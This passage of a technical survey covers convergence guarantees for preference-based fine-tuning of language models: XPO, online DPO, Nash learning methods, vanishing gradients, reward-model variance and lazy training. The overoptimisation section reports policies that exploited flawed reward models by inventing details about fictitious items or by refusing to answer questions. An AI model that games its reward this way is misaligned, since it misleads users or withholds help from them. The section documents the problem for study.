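up to logarithms, where n is the batch size, d is the number of features and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix under π*. This form assumes that β is about 1/R, which keeps the rewards bounded. A round that brings the policy closer to θ* therefore also makes the next batch more informative.

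The effect can be large. Suppose that C(r) has its worst-case value e^(2r), that training starts at distance 10, and that the batch is just large enough for the first round to halve this distance. The next two rounds reduce it from 5 to 0.034 and then to 0.00023. A learner that kept sampling from the starting policy would need a batch about 450 million times as large to get as close.

The main condition is that n exceeds C(R) by a factor that depends on d, R and λ. The distance then shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. Kim and colleagues also assume that λ is positive, that C(r) does not grow too irregularly, and that the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

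For a final distance of ε, they give the total number of comparisons as the larger of R²/ε² and C(R)·log(R/ε), focusing on the dependence on R and ε. They also prove that any method that uses only comparisons of the reference policy's responses needs about C(R)/ε² comparisons in the worst case. If C(R) = 10^6, R = 10, ε = 0.01 and all constants are 1, this is about 7 million comparisons online and 10 billion offline.

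This is consistent with the example in which online DPO failed, because a batch larger than C(R) is large enough to include some of the rare good responses. When coverage is poor, the learner therefore needs many comparisons in the first round. With 1,000 features, λ = 0.001, R = 10 and worst-case coverage, the theorem's constants require about 3 × 10^20 comparisons per round.

Offline data can be much better if the responses are chosen carefully. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution that spreads comparisons evenly over the feature space. Two rounds of about d·R²/ε² comparisons are then enough, whatever the coverage of the reference policy, with the error measured in the directions that matter under π*. But computing this distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses for every prompt, which is impossible for text.

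Their experiments are consistent with the theory but don't test its rate. On a summarisation task with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, online DPO improved over five rounds, while offline DPO levelled off and then got worse. The offline model trained for five epochs on the first round's data, so the online model also saw five times as many labelled pairs. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three online rounds raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%, while three offline epochs raised it to 41.3%. These results don't show how much of the gain came from better coverage.

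### The computational cost of a poor reference policy

XPO needs few comparisons when coverage is poor, but it still has to find the responses worth comparing. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how much work this takes by counting the responses an algorithm must sample from models, whether or not anyone judges them. They work with log-linear policies and numerical rewards, and note that their main algorithms extend to comparisons.

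They measure coverage by the largest ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), here called C*. They prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm must either ask for feedback on a constant fraction of all responses or draw a number of samples of order

min{ C*, e^(1/(2β)) },

provided that there are at least 1/β³ features. In their construction, a single hidden response has a high reward. The algorithm can search for weights that make it likely, which takes exponentially many attempts in the number of features, or it can sample from the reference policy until the response appears.

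The KL penalty limits how many samples are needed because it limits how far π* moves from the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, C* is at most e^(1/β). If the best response has reference probability 10^−15, the optimum at β = 0.05 gives it a probability of less than one in a million, so missing it makes almost no difference. At β = 0.02, the optimum can give it nearly all the probability, and C* is then about 10^15. Finding it by sampling a million responses per second would take about 30 years. The lower bound guarantees only that some problems with this coverage need about 7 × 10^10 samples.

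Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose computation grows only polynomially with C*. It draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy but requests feedback on a pair only when the difference between the two responses' features points in a direction that earlier pairs cover poorly. The number of pairs that need feedback depends on the number of features, not on coverage. The algorithm then fits a reward by least squares and uses rejection sampling to sample from an improved policy. It draws responses from the reference policy and keeps those with a high estimated reward more often.

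The number of reward queries is of order d²/(β·ε) for rewards between 0 and 1 and ε below β. The number of samples is of order C*/β² times the square of the number of queries. With 1,000 features and β = ε = 0.05, this gives 4 × 10^8 queries and about 6 × 10^19 samples even if C* = 1. Running the final policy also takes a lot of computation, since each response can require about C* draws from the reference model.

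Another of their theorems concerns algorithms that explore only with policies from the log-linear class, as XPO and online DPO do. If the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, is true, no such algorithm can in general both need only polynomial data and run in polynomial time, even if the running time may grow polynomially with e^(1/β). The proof encodes a hard logic problem in the features. Policies whose weights don't solve the problem almost always give a useless response, so useful exploration requires solving it. XPO's argmin therefore cannot be computed efficiently for every set of features, although the features of real language models may make it much easier to compute.

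Exploring token by token can reduce the computation needed. For the earlier 50-token response with probability 0.5 per token, the ratio can be about 10^15 for the whole response but is at most 2 for each token. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time depends on the token-level ratio. It requires the optimal policy to be log-linear at every token, which a reward that is linear in the features does not guarantee.

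### From exact optimisation to gradient steps

| Method | Responses compared | Optimisation assumed in each round |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | Current and reference policy | Non-convex, even for log-linear policies |
| Bai and colleagues | Not specified in the theorem | Generally non-convex |
| Li and Yan | Current and previous policy | Generally non-convex, even for a table |
| Online DPO, as analysed by Kim and colleagues | Both from the current policy | Convex for log-linear policies |
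| SpannerSampling | Reference policy and a reweighted version of it | Least squares, plus rejection sampling |

The optimistic methods are non-convex because they add the best value attainable under a reward. This value is a maximum of linear functions of the reward, so it is convex. The learner maximises this convex function, which can have many local maxima. A guarantee for gradient training would have to show that the features of language models rule out bad local maxima, and the hardness theorem implies that such a proof cannot work for all features.

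Online DPO with log-linear policies comes closest to a complete guarantee, because its loss is convex and gradient descent finds the minimum. But poor coverage slows the optimisation too. The curvature of the loss in the worst direction can be up to about C(r)/λ times smaller than its maximum, and plain gradient descent can need on the order of that many steps. With C(r) = 10^6 and λ = 0.001, this is about 10^9 steps in the first round.

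For a neural network, C(r) and λ change as the features change during training. In the kernel regime they would stay nearly fixed, and the convex argument might carry over with an added linearisation error. That error would have to be small even in directions the data barely cover, and the proof would have to start from pretrained weights instead of random ones. Outside the kernel regime, both the coverage measure and the optimisation argument need replacing. Kim and colleagues define a form of coverage for nonlinear policies, for a variant of the method that learns from differences in reward scores, but their theorem again assumes an exact argmin. Foster and colleagues describe efficient exploration with nonlinear policies as perhaps the most important question their work leaves open.

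## Proofs for general preferences: convergence to a Nash policy

Bradley–Terry rewards cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose response A beats B in 70% of comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. A 70% win rate requires a reward difference of log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. A's reward would have to be 0.85 above B's, B's 0.85 above C's, and C's 0.85 above A's, but these three differences must sum to zero. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so fine-tuning on it leaves the reference policy unchanged. If that policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, always answering C would beat it 64% of the time.

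Preferences pooled across annotators can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent, as Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) note in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. If a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

### The preference game

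Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and co-authors introduced in 2023, replaces the reward with a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and the policy whose response is preferred wins. P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that π wins against π′. A Nash policy is one that no other policy beats more than half the time.

If a policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, then A wins against it with probability 0.5 + 0.2(b − c), B with probability 0.5 + 0.2(c − a), and C with probability 0.5 + 0.2(a − b). All three are at most 0.5 only if a = b = c, so the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time.

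Fine-tuning also has to keep the model near its reference policy, so the regularised game penalises both players:

P_β(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β·KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The penalty makes the payoff strictly concave in one policy and strictly convex in the other, so there is exactly one equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains. It satisfies

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(P(y ≻ π* | x)/β).

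This is the closed-form optimum from reward-based fine-tuning, with the win rate against π* as the reward. Because π* appears on both sides, the formula doesn't give it directly. For the reference policy above and β = 0.1, the numerical solution is a policy that answers A 58% of the time, B 8% and C 34%. Always answering C would still beat this policy 60% of the time, but the added KL penalty would exceed the gain in win rate.

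### Why gradient play can circle

In self-play, the policy takes gradient steps to raise its win rate against its current version. In the cycle, a policy that mostly answers A moves toward C, then toward B, then back to A. Without a penalty, natural-gradient steps on a tabular policy keep the product of the three answer probabilities, a·b·c, constant as the step size approaches zero, so the policy orbits the Nash policy forever. With any fixed step size, it spirals outward.

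The KL penalty stops the orbit. For a table and tiny natural-gradient steps, the contributions of the preferences to the distance from π* cancel exactly, which leaves

d/dt KL(π* ‖ π_t) = −β·[ KL(π* ‖ π_t) + KL(π_t ‖ π*) ].

The distance therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−βt), and this contraction comes entirely from the penalty. When β is small, the contraction is weak and larger steps can overshoot.

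Even when the policy circles without converging, its average over time can converge to the Nash policy. But using that average means storing every checkpoint and picking one at random for each response, which Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call prohibitive for language models. Averaging the checkpoints' weights doesn't average their probabilities. A developer who deploys one model therefore needs a guarantee that the last iterate converges.

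### Nash-MD and online IPO

Nash-MD, by Munos and co-authors, changes the opponent. At each step it forms a mixture π̃ ∝ π_t^(1−ηβ)·π_ref^(ηβ) and updates to

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃(y)·exp(η·P(y ≻ π̃)).

Zhou and colleagues give the KL divergence of the last iterate from π* after T steps as order (1 − ηβ)^T + η/β. The second term doesn't shrink with training, so the step size η has to be small. With β = 0.1, η = 0.001 and constants of 1, the second term is 0.01, and the first shrinks tenfold every 23,000 steps or so. Setting η based on T gives a convergence rate of about 1/T. Sampling from the mixture π̃ is slow for language models.

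Online IPO, the online version of identity preference optimisation, avoids the mixture. It draws two responses y and y′ from the current policy, asks a judge which is better, and takes a gradient step on

( log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π_θ(y′)/π_ref(y′)) − (p − ½)/β )²,

where p is 1 if y wins and 0 otherwise. The step treats the sampling distribution as fixed. On average, it is proportional to the policy gradient for beating the current policy under the KL penalty, and for a table that gradient is zero only at π*. Calandriello and co-authors showed in 2024 that online IPO converges to the regularised Nash policy, but according to Tiapkin and colleagues they gave no explicit rate.

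### Looking one step ahead

EGPO counters the circling by computing a look-ahead policy before each update. The best response to a policy π has scores θ_ref + P(· ≻ π)/β. To get the look-ahead policy, EGPO moves the current scores a fraction ηβ of the way toward those of the best response to the current policy. It then goes back to the original scores and moves them the same fraction of the way toward those of the best response to the look-ahead policy.

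With exact win rates, each update multiplies the KL divergence from π* by at most 1 − ηβ, and this bound applies to the last iterate. The theorem requires η ≤ 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1), where |Y| is the number of responses. With three responses and β = 0.1, a tenfold reduction takes about 160 updates at the largest allowed step size. With 10^470 responses, the largest allowed step size is around 10^−471.

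Noise in the estimated win rates leaves this convergence rate unchanged but adds a floor of 4σ²·log(3|Y|)/β, where σ² measures the noise. A single comparison has σ² of at most 1/4. In the three-response example, averaging n comparisons gives a floor of about 22/n, so a floor of 0.01 requires 2,200 comparisons per response for each half of each update. Smaller steps don't lower the floor. The proof assumes independent noise for every response, which in practice requires separate comparisons for each one.

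Zhou and colleagues also prove that exact EGPO comes within ε of the Nash policy of the unregularised game in about 1/(ηε) updates, provided the reference policy is uniform and β is proportional to ε.

### Online IPO when weights control the policy

These rates all apply to tabular policies. Tiapkin and colleagues analyse online IPO for any differentiable policy over finitely many responses, using clipping to limit extreme gradients. They define the shortfall S(π) as the amount by which the best opponent's payoff P_β exceeds one half. This equals β times the KL divergence from π to its best response, so it is zero only at π*.

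Their proof needs conditions to replace convexity. The policy must change by at most G times the distance the weights move, and the objective against a fixed opponent must be smooth, with constant L. A form of the PL condition must also hold:

‖∇J‖² + ε_PL ≥ 2m·S(π_θ).

The term ε_PL allows for policies that the network cannot represent. For softmax tables, a correction after each step keeps the policy in a region where this inequality holds with a fixed m, and the correction does not increase S.

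The remaining condition, βm ≥ G², accounts for the opponent changing at each step. A gradient step of size γ improves the policy against its previous version by about γ‖∇J‖². The opponent then becomes the updated policy, which can undo some of that improvement. The amount undone is at most about (γG/2)·‖∇J‖·√(2S/β), which the PL condition bounds by (γ/2)·‖∇J‖²·G/√(βm). If βm ≥ G², this is at most half of the improvement.

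Under these conditions and with exact gradients, S shrinks by a factor of 1 − m/(4L) per step, down to a floor of order ε_PL/m. With sampled comparisons, S at step t is of order 1/t, again up to a floor, with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound grows only like 1 + log(1/δ), so cutting the failure probability δ from 5% to 0.1% roughly doubles it.

The batch size must grow in proportion to t, because the moving opponent makes the effect of noise proportional to the step size rather than its square. For tables with one prompt, reducing the shortfall to ε therefore takes about ε^(−2) comparisons. For the broader class with many prompts, it takes about ε^(−4).

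Policies in that broader class must meet the same two conditions as in the 2024 bilevel proof, one on the Fisher matrix and one on the advantages. Tiapkin and colleagues don't show that any particular neural network meets them, and most language models violate the Fisher matrix condition.

Even for tabular policies, βm ≥ G² is restrictive. The paper's constants are G = 1 and m = β·e^(−2/β)·c², where c is at most 1/(|Y|(|Y| + 1)), so β must exceed |Y|(|Y| + 1). With three responses, β must be at least about 13. The regularised Nash policy can then change the odds between two responses by at most 8%, so the theorem applies only when there is almost nothing to learn.

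Tiapkin and colleagues say it is unclear whether the condition is necessary or an artefact of their analysis. The cycle suggests the condition is much stronger than necessary. With a uniform reference policy, exact gradient steps that start near π* converge for every β > 0 if the step size is below 6β/(β² + 0.013). At β = 0.01, that limit is about 4.5.

### The proximal-point method

Their remedy is to solve a sequence of easier games. In the proximal-point method, each outer step adds a second KL penalty, of strength β/η, for leaving the previous outer policy π_k. The inner game then has a total penalty of β(1 + 1/η), which a small η can make as large as the theorem needs. Online IPO approximately solves the inner game, and its solution becomes π_{k+1}. The second penalty moves with the policy, so it slows training without changing the destination:

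KL(π* ‖ π_k) ≤ (1 + η/2)^(−k)·KL(π* ‖ π_0) + error from the inner games.

The combined method keeps the high-probability guarantee for the last iterate and needs no lower bound on β. Its sample complexity has the same order in ε, but avoiding the restriction on β takes more computation. With three responses and β = 0.1, the inner penalty must still reach about 13, so η is at most about 0.008. Reducing the bound tenfold then takes about 600 outer steps, each of which requires solving a game. The number of outer steps grows with the square of the number of responses.

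The theorem doesn't cover the practical version, Nash Prox, which replaces the outer loop with a slowly moving average of the weights and penalises divergence from that averaged model.

### Language-model experiments

Tiapkin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on prompts from the RLHFlow collection, after supervised training on data from the same source. They trained only small low-rank adapters and used a 2-billion-parameter model as the judge. A separate 27-billion-parameter judge then compared the resulting models on held-out prompts. Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons against the supervised model, 56.3% against online IPO and 53.4% against online DPO, with margins of error of at most 1.7 points. Online DPO also beat online IPO, winning 52.8% of comparisons, although DPO assumes Bradley–Terry preferences. The four models form a consistent ranking, so these results provide no evidence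 that the gain came from handling cycles.

Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO by fine-tuning gemma-2-2b-it on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset for 10 epochs. A second copy of the model, trained on open preference data, supplied the preferences for both training and evaluation. In their theory, they draw the compared responses uniformly from all possible responses, but in practice they sampled from the current model at a high temperature. EGPO's two best checkpoints beat the reference model 76.9% and 77.4% of the time, compared with at most 72.9% for any other method. Against its closest rival, magnetic preference optimisation (MPO), EGPO won between 50.6% and 53.1% of the time.

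They take one result as evidence of non-transitive preferences. MPO does slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference model but beats Nash-MD directly, with win rates of 50.8% to 53.6%. But this order is transitive, since MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the reference. The pattern can arise even if each comparison follows a Bradley–Terry model, because the win rates average over responses of varying quality.

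Neither language-model experiment measures the distance to the Nash policy. Measuring it would require searching for the strongest opponent, whereas a win rate against a few other models only shows how the policy does against those models. Tiapkin and colleagues did measure it in a small synthetic game, where Nash Prox did best, online DPO diverged, and online IPO did not improve steadily.

### From tables to networks

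The proofs for Nash-MD and EGPO cover only tabular policies, and Zhou and colleagues list log-linear policies and function approximation as future work. Several results from 2026 improve the rates but have the same limitation. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that the last iterate of a mirror-descent method converges exponentially fast, but the method updates probability distributions directly. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) bounds the number of comparisons needed when the set of policies is finite.

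Two other papers study matrix games in which players see only noisy outcomes. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026), the best possible high-probability convergence rate for the last iterate is t^(−1/4) if players don't see each other's actions. The paper achieves t^(−1/2) when they do, as in preference learning, where both responses are recorded. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) also achieves the best possible dependence on the number of actions, up to logarithmic factors, but that number is still 10^470 when each action is a whole response.

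*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves a convergence theorem that does cover neural networks. If two networks, each with one hidden layer, are wide enough and take alternating gradient steps, then with high probability they reach an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). As in the kernel regime, the weights stay close to their starting values, which preserves a PL condition for both players. The required width is of order n³/d for n training inputs of dimension d, or about a billion neurons for 10,000 inputs of dimension 1,000, with other constants set to 1.

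The theorem doesn't apply to the preference game with softmax policies because it requires each player's own loss to be strongly convex in the network's outputs. A language model's outputs are scores, and the KL penalty levels off as the scores grow. With two responses and a uniform reference policy, the penalty never exceeds log 2, so it cannot be strongly convex. The theorem also uses two separate networks updated in turn, whereas online IPO trains one network against itself.

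| Result | Policy | Guarantee for the last iterate |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Table | About 1/T, to the regularised Nash policy |
| Zhou and colleagues | Table | (1 − ηβ)^T, plus a floor set by noise |
| Tiapkin and colleagues, online IPO | Table, or parametrised with a PL condition | About 1/t with high probability, if βm ≥ G² |
| Tiapkin and colleagues, proximal point | Same | Same order of samples, for any β up to 1 |
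| Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis | Two wide networks | Exponentially fast, but not for softmax preference games |

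## Bounds and experiments on vanishing gradients in language models

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that a prompt contributes almost nothing to the policy gradient if the model's responses to it all earn nearly the same reward. Developers can estimate the spread of those rewards from a handful of sampled responses, whereas nobody can compute the constants in the tabular and log-linear convergence rates for a language model.

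### A bound from the spread of rewards

Let V(x) be the expected reward on prompt x, with rewards between −1 and 1, and let STD(x) be the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses. The theorem states that

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6·L·M·STD(x)^(2/3),

where L is the length of a response in tokens and M limits how strongly the token scores react to a change in the weights.

The proof separates responses whose rewards are within a distance c of the average from the outliers. By Chebyshev's inequality, the outliers have a total probability of at most STD²/c², so they contribute at most 4·L·M·STD²/c² to the gradient. For the remaining responses, no choice of token changes the expected reward by more than 2c, which limits their contribution to 2·L·M·c. Setting c = STD^(2/3) and adding the two contributions gives the bound.

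A shorter argument gives the stronger bound ‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ √L·M·STD(x). Subtracting the average reward from each reward leaves the gradient unchanged, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its norm is at most STD(x) times the root-mean-square norm of ∇log π. That root-mean-square norm is at most √L·M because the contributions of different tokens to ∇log π are uncorrelated.

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0, the reward's standard deviation is 0.032 when the model is right with probability 0.001 and 0.5 when it is right half the time. The original bound on the gradient is then about 6 times smaller in the first case, and the stronger bound about 16 times smaller. The gradient itself can differ by more than this. In the two-response model with p = σ(θ) and no KL penalty, the slope is p(1 − p), which is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5.

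The policies on the earlier plateaus gave the same response every time. Language models rarely do, but the new condition also covers models whose responses vary. If a model wrote a thousand different answers to a maths problem and all of them were wrong, the gradient for that problem would still be close to zero. Clipping doesn't help, because PPO's gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient at the start of each iteration.

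### Reachable in principle

In the two-response model without a KL penalty, gradient ascent takes about 1,000 units of time to reach p = 0.5 from p = 0.001, and about 10^15 units from p = 10^−15. The same convergence theorem covers both starting points, so an asymptotic guarantee doesn't distinguish a feasible run from one too long to complete.

Supervised fine-tuning, which raises the log-probability of a given good response, takes about 8 units of time if that response starts with probability 0.001 and 36 if it starts with probability 10^−15. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast for linear classifiers. Policy gradient needs time that grows at least as fast as 1/STD², whereas supervised training needs only about log(1/STD).

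These calculations treat each prompt separately. In a real network, gradients from other prompts can raise the reward on a prompt that contributes no gradient itself, so experiments are needed to measure how much vanishing gradients matter.

### The first experiments

Razin and colleagues ran PPO on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, with GPT-2 and T5-base as the starting models. On three of the datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no spread in reward across outputs. One of these was NarrativeQA, which contains questions about passages. The correlation between a prompt's initial spread and the change in its reward was 0.48 under PPO and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning, so PPO mostly left the reward unchanged on prompts with almost no initial spread.

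Poor sampling could also explain this result, since a model that never produces a good answer can't learn from one. To rule this out, the paper uses small classifiers with so few possible outputs that the gradient can be computed exactly. For some inputs, the correct label was one that pretraining had made very unlikely. Policy gradient still failed to learn these inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training learned them quickly.

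On NarrativeQA, PPO alone reached a training reward of 0.101. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses all gave lower training rewards. A supervised phase before PPO raised the result to 0.537. Some of that gain came from the supervised phase itself, but PPO also added roughly 5 to 18 times as much reward after it as it did alone. A shorter supervised phase, with 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the labelled examples, gave 96% of the reward that a full phase did.

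These models are small by current standards, and the study didn't use rewards learned from human feedback. The next paper in this line of work used learned reward models.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, whereas the gradient depends on the distances between them.

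Suppose a policy gives responses A and B about equally often and almost never gives C, and the true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. One reward model scores them 0.501, 0.5 and 0, which ranks them correctly. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, which wrongly ranks C above B. Training with the second model shifts the policy from B to A about 1,000 times as fast.

Their main theorem applies to any network with a softmax output, with or without a KL penalty. For exact gradients and very small steps, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

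(average reward variance)^(−1/3) / (L²·M²),

where the variance is for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The bound holds whether one measures progress by the learned reward or the true one. For tables, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly is fast.

The bound is very loose. For the two-response model starting at p = 0.001, it guarantees only that a gain of 0.5 takes at least 0.07 units of time, but the gain actually takes about 1,000. The bound shows that training must slow down as the variance goes to zero, but not that any actual run is slow.

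The experiments fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on prompts from UltraFeedback, with a strong reward model, ArmoRM, standing in for human judgement. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of data. A sixth used ArmoRM's scores, shrunk a thousandfold on half of the prompts. The sixth model ranks every pair correctly but has the lowest variance, 0.11 compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. For the first two epochs or so, training on one of the learned models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly.

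After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. Both figures come from only six reward models, one of them designed to be accurate and slow. In three further sets of runs with Pythia-1B, the correlation for variance was between 0.26 and 0.41. Variance correlated much more strongly with the gain in the *learned* reward, at 0.66 to 0.98.

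Variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that trains one language model quickly may give another almost no gradient. In runs with several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models, the best of four public reward models varied with the starting model. This is a problem for leaderboards that rank reward models without reference to the policy they will train. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, avoids the problem because only the order of the scores matters.

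### Testing the remedies

**A better starting model** has the most support. In the 2025 theorem for tabular policies, training on a well-chosen reward raises the true reward in time of order 1/π₀(y), where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving a sufficiently good response y. Making y ten times as likely at the start therefore cuts this bound about tenfold, but someone has to supply good responses.

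**Reward normalisation** can mean two things. One is multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a constant, which enlarges the noise along with the gradient. This didn't change the trends in preliminary runs by Razin and colleagues. The other, used in GRPO, is dividing by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. This would largely undo the flaw that Razin and colleagues built into their sixth reward model, but they didn't test that because their GRPO runs used only the public reward models.

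GRPO's normalisation helps less with rare successes than it seems to. In the two-response model, dividing by the exact standard deviation would reduce the gap in gradient size between p = 0.001 and p = 0.5 from a factor of 250 to 16. But GRPO estimates the standard deviation from a group of samples. With groups of eight, more than 99% of the groups at p = 0.001 contain no success and give no gradient, and the gap is still a factor of about 176.

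*BNPO* (2025) presents dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards as a way to reduce noise when rewards vary widely. The division also changes the objective. For a 0/1 reward with success probability p, dividing by the exact standard deviation gives the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the gradient of p, which puts more weight on prompts that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. A convergence proof for expected reward therefore doesn't automatically apply.

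Choosing prompts by their reward variance concentrates samples on prompts the model can learn from. *MMR1* (2025) supports this with a theorem that the expected improvement is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance. Such a result needs conditions on the policy, because in the cosine example from the section on bilevel proofs, the gradient is zero at the bad local maximum even though the reward variance there is 0.24. Choosing prompts this way also neglects the hardest ones, since a prompt with a success rate of 0.001 will usually show no variance in a small sample. The model can then improve on it only through what it learns from other prompts.

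High variance isn't always useful either. *ARIA* (2025) reports more efficient training of language agents after giving similar actions a shared reward, which reduces the variance. When an action succeeds or fails by chance, its reward varies even if every action is equally good, so this variation doesn't help identify which action to prefer. Averaging over similar actions removes some of it. This finding is compatible with the theorems of Razin and colleagues, which concern rewards that are fixed for each response and so lack this noise.

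*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) complicates the advice further by proving that a likely response of middling quality can delay policy gradient for an arbitrarily long time. The three-response example showed a mild case, in which the best response took about 2,000 steps to pass a probability of one half. If the reward model wrongly gives the second-best response 0 instead of 0.9, it takes fewer than 60 steps. The error helps because the policy is no longer rewarded for the response it already prefers.

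By the same reasoning, giving partial credit for partly correct answers can slow training if the model is much more likely to produce those than fully correct ones. Shang and colleagues also designed accuracy measures that count only the ranking errors likely to harm training. These measures usually predict RLHF results better than ordinary accuracy does, though the correlation can be weak. The theorems cover log-linear policies with a single prompt and exact gradients.

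### When faster optimisation makes the policy worse

All of these remedies help training maximise the learned reward. If that reward is wrong about some responses, maximising it can lower true quality, a problem researchers call overoptimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one such error, in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies.

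Training on a flawed reward model can raise the true reward at first and lower it later. Suppose a prompt has a good, an ordinary and a flawed response, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, but the reward model gives the flawed response a 2 and scores the other two correctly. With β = 0.1 and small natural-gradient steps, training passes through policies proportional to π_ref·exp(k·r), where r is the learned reward and k rises from 0 towards 10. The average learned reward rises throughout, from 0.50 to 1.98. The average true reward rises from 0.50 to 0.88 at k = 3, then falls to 0.54 at k = 5 and ends at −0.96.

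The plain gradient would take longer to find the flawed response because that response starts out very unlikely. Slow optimisation therefore gives some protection if training stops early. Shang and colleagues prove that reward errors have little effect if the misjudged responses start out unlikely enough, but the required bound on their probability tightens exponentially with training time. With features of length 1, reward errors of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the misjudged responses must start with a total probability below 2 × 10^−14 for the guarantee to hold after 3 units of time.

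The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts how Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented overoptimisation in 2023. Their method, described in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), uses a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trains a smaller model to imitate it. Researchers can then train a policy on the smaller model and track the policy's score under the gold model.

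*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this design with policies and learned reward models built on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. Its gold reward is the average of two larger reward models. Over 600 steps of RLOO with β = 0.005, between 41% and 66% of the gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. In one Qwen run, this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end, and the gold reward stopped improving at about step 370.

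The gold reward levelled off and fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty. However, changes were much larger in separate tests on factual questions and on invented studies, laws and companies.

| Policy | Reward model | Correct answers | Questions left unanswered | Made up details about invented items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before RL) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
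| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before RL) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen model rewarded confident detail, and the Llama model rewarded explanations of how to look something up, so the policies learned to produce those things. One policy almost stopped answering factual questions, but an average score over ordinary prompts didn't show this. The policies are small, and the gold reward is also a model, although independent AI judges agreed with it on about 86% of pairs.

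To see why the convergence theorems miss this, write r for the learned reward and r_true for the true one. For any policy π,

E_π[r_true] = E_π[r] − E_π[r − r_true].

The bounds involving the number of updates, the network's width, the critic's error and the concentrability coefficients concern how well training maximises the first term on the right, less the KL penalty. They don't include the second term, which is the average amount by which the reward model overrates the policy's own responses. The KL penalty can limit this overrating but doesn't measure it.

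*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies the missing part by writing the change in true reward as the covariance, under the reference policy, between r_true and the ratio π/π_ref. In the earlier example, this ratio ends at about 978 for the flawed response, so an error on one response in a thousand determines the outcome.

The bounds for learning from preference data, such as the one for XPO, account for errors in the estimated reward, but they assume exact optimisation in every round.

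## Measurements of whether fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime

The kernel-regime theorems require networks far too wide to build, but a real language model could still behave as they describe if its gradient features barely change during fine-tuning. Researchers can check this directly, and have done so mostly for supervised fine-tuning, with a few recent checks for DPO and reinforcement learning.

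### Lazy training comes from scale

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed that lazy training depends on how a model's output is scaled, not on width itself. Let the output be f = α·h(θ), where h starts near zero. To raise f by 1, training only has to change h by 1/α. If α is large, the weights barely move and the gradients of h stay almost the same. In the wide networks of the earlier theorems, the factor 1/√m has this effect as the width m grows, but a large enough α makes any smooth model lazy. They also found that convolutional image classifiers performed worse when trained this way, so networks that are easy to analyse may not be useful in practice.

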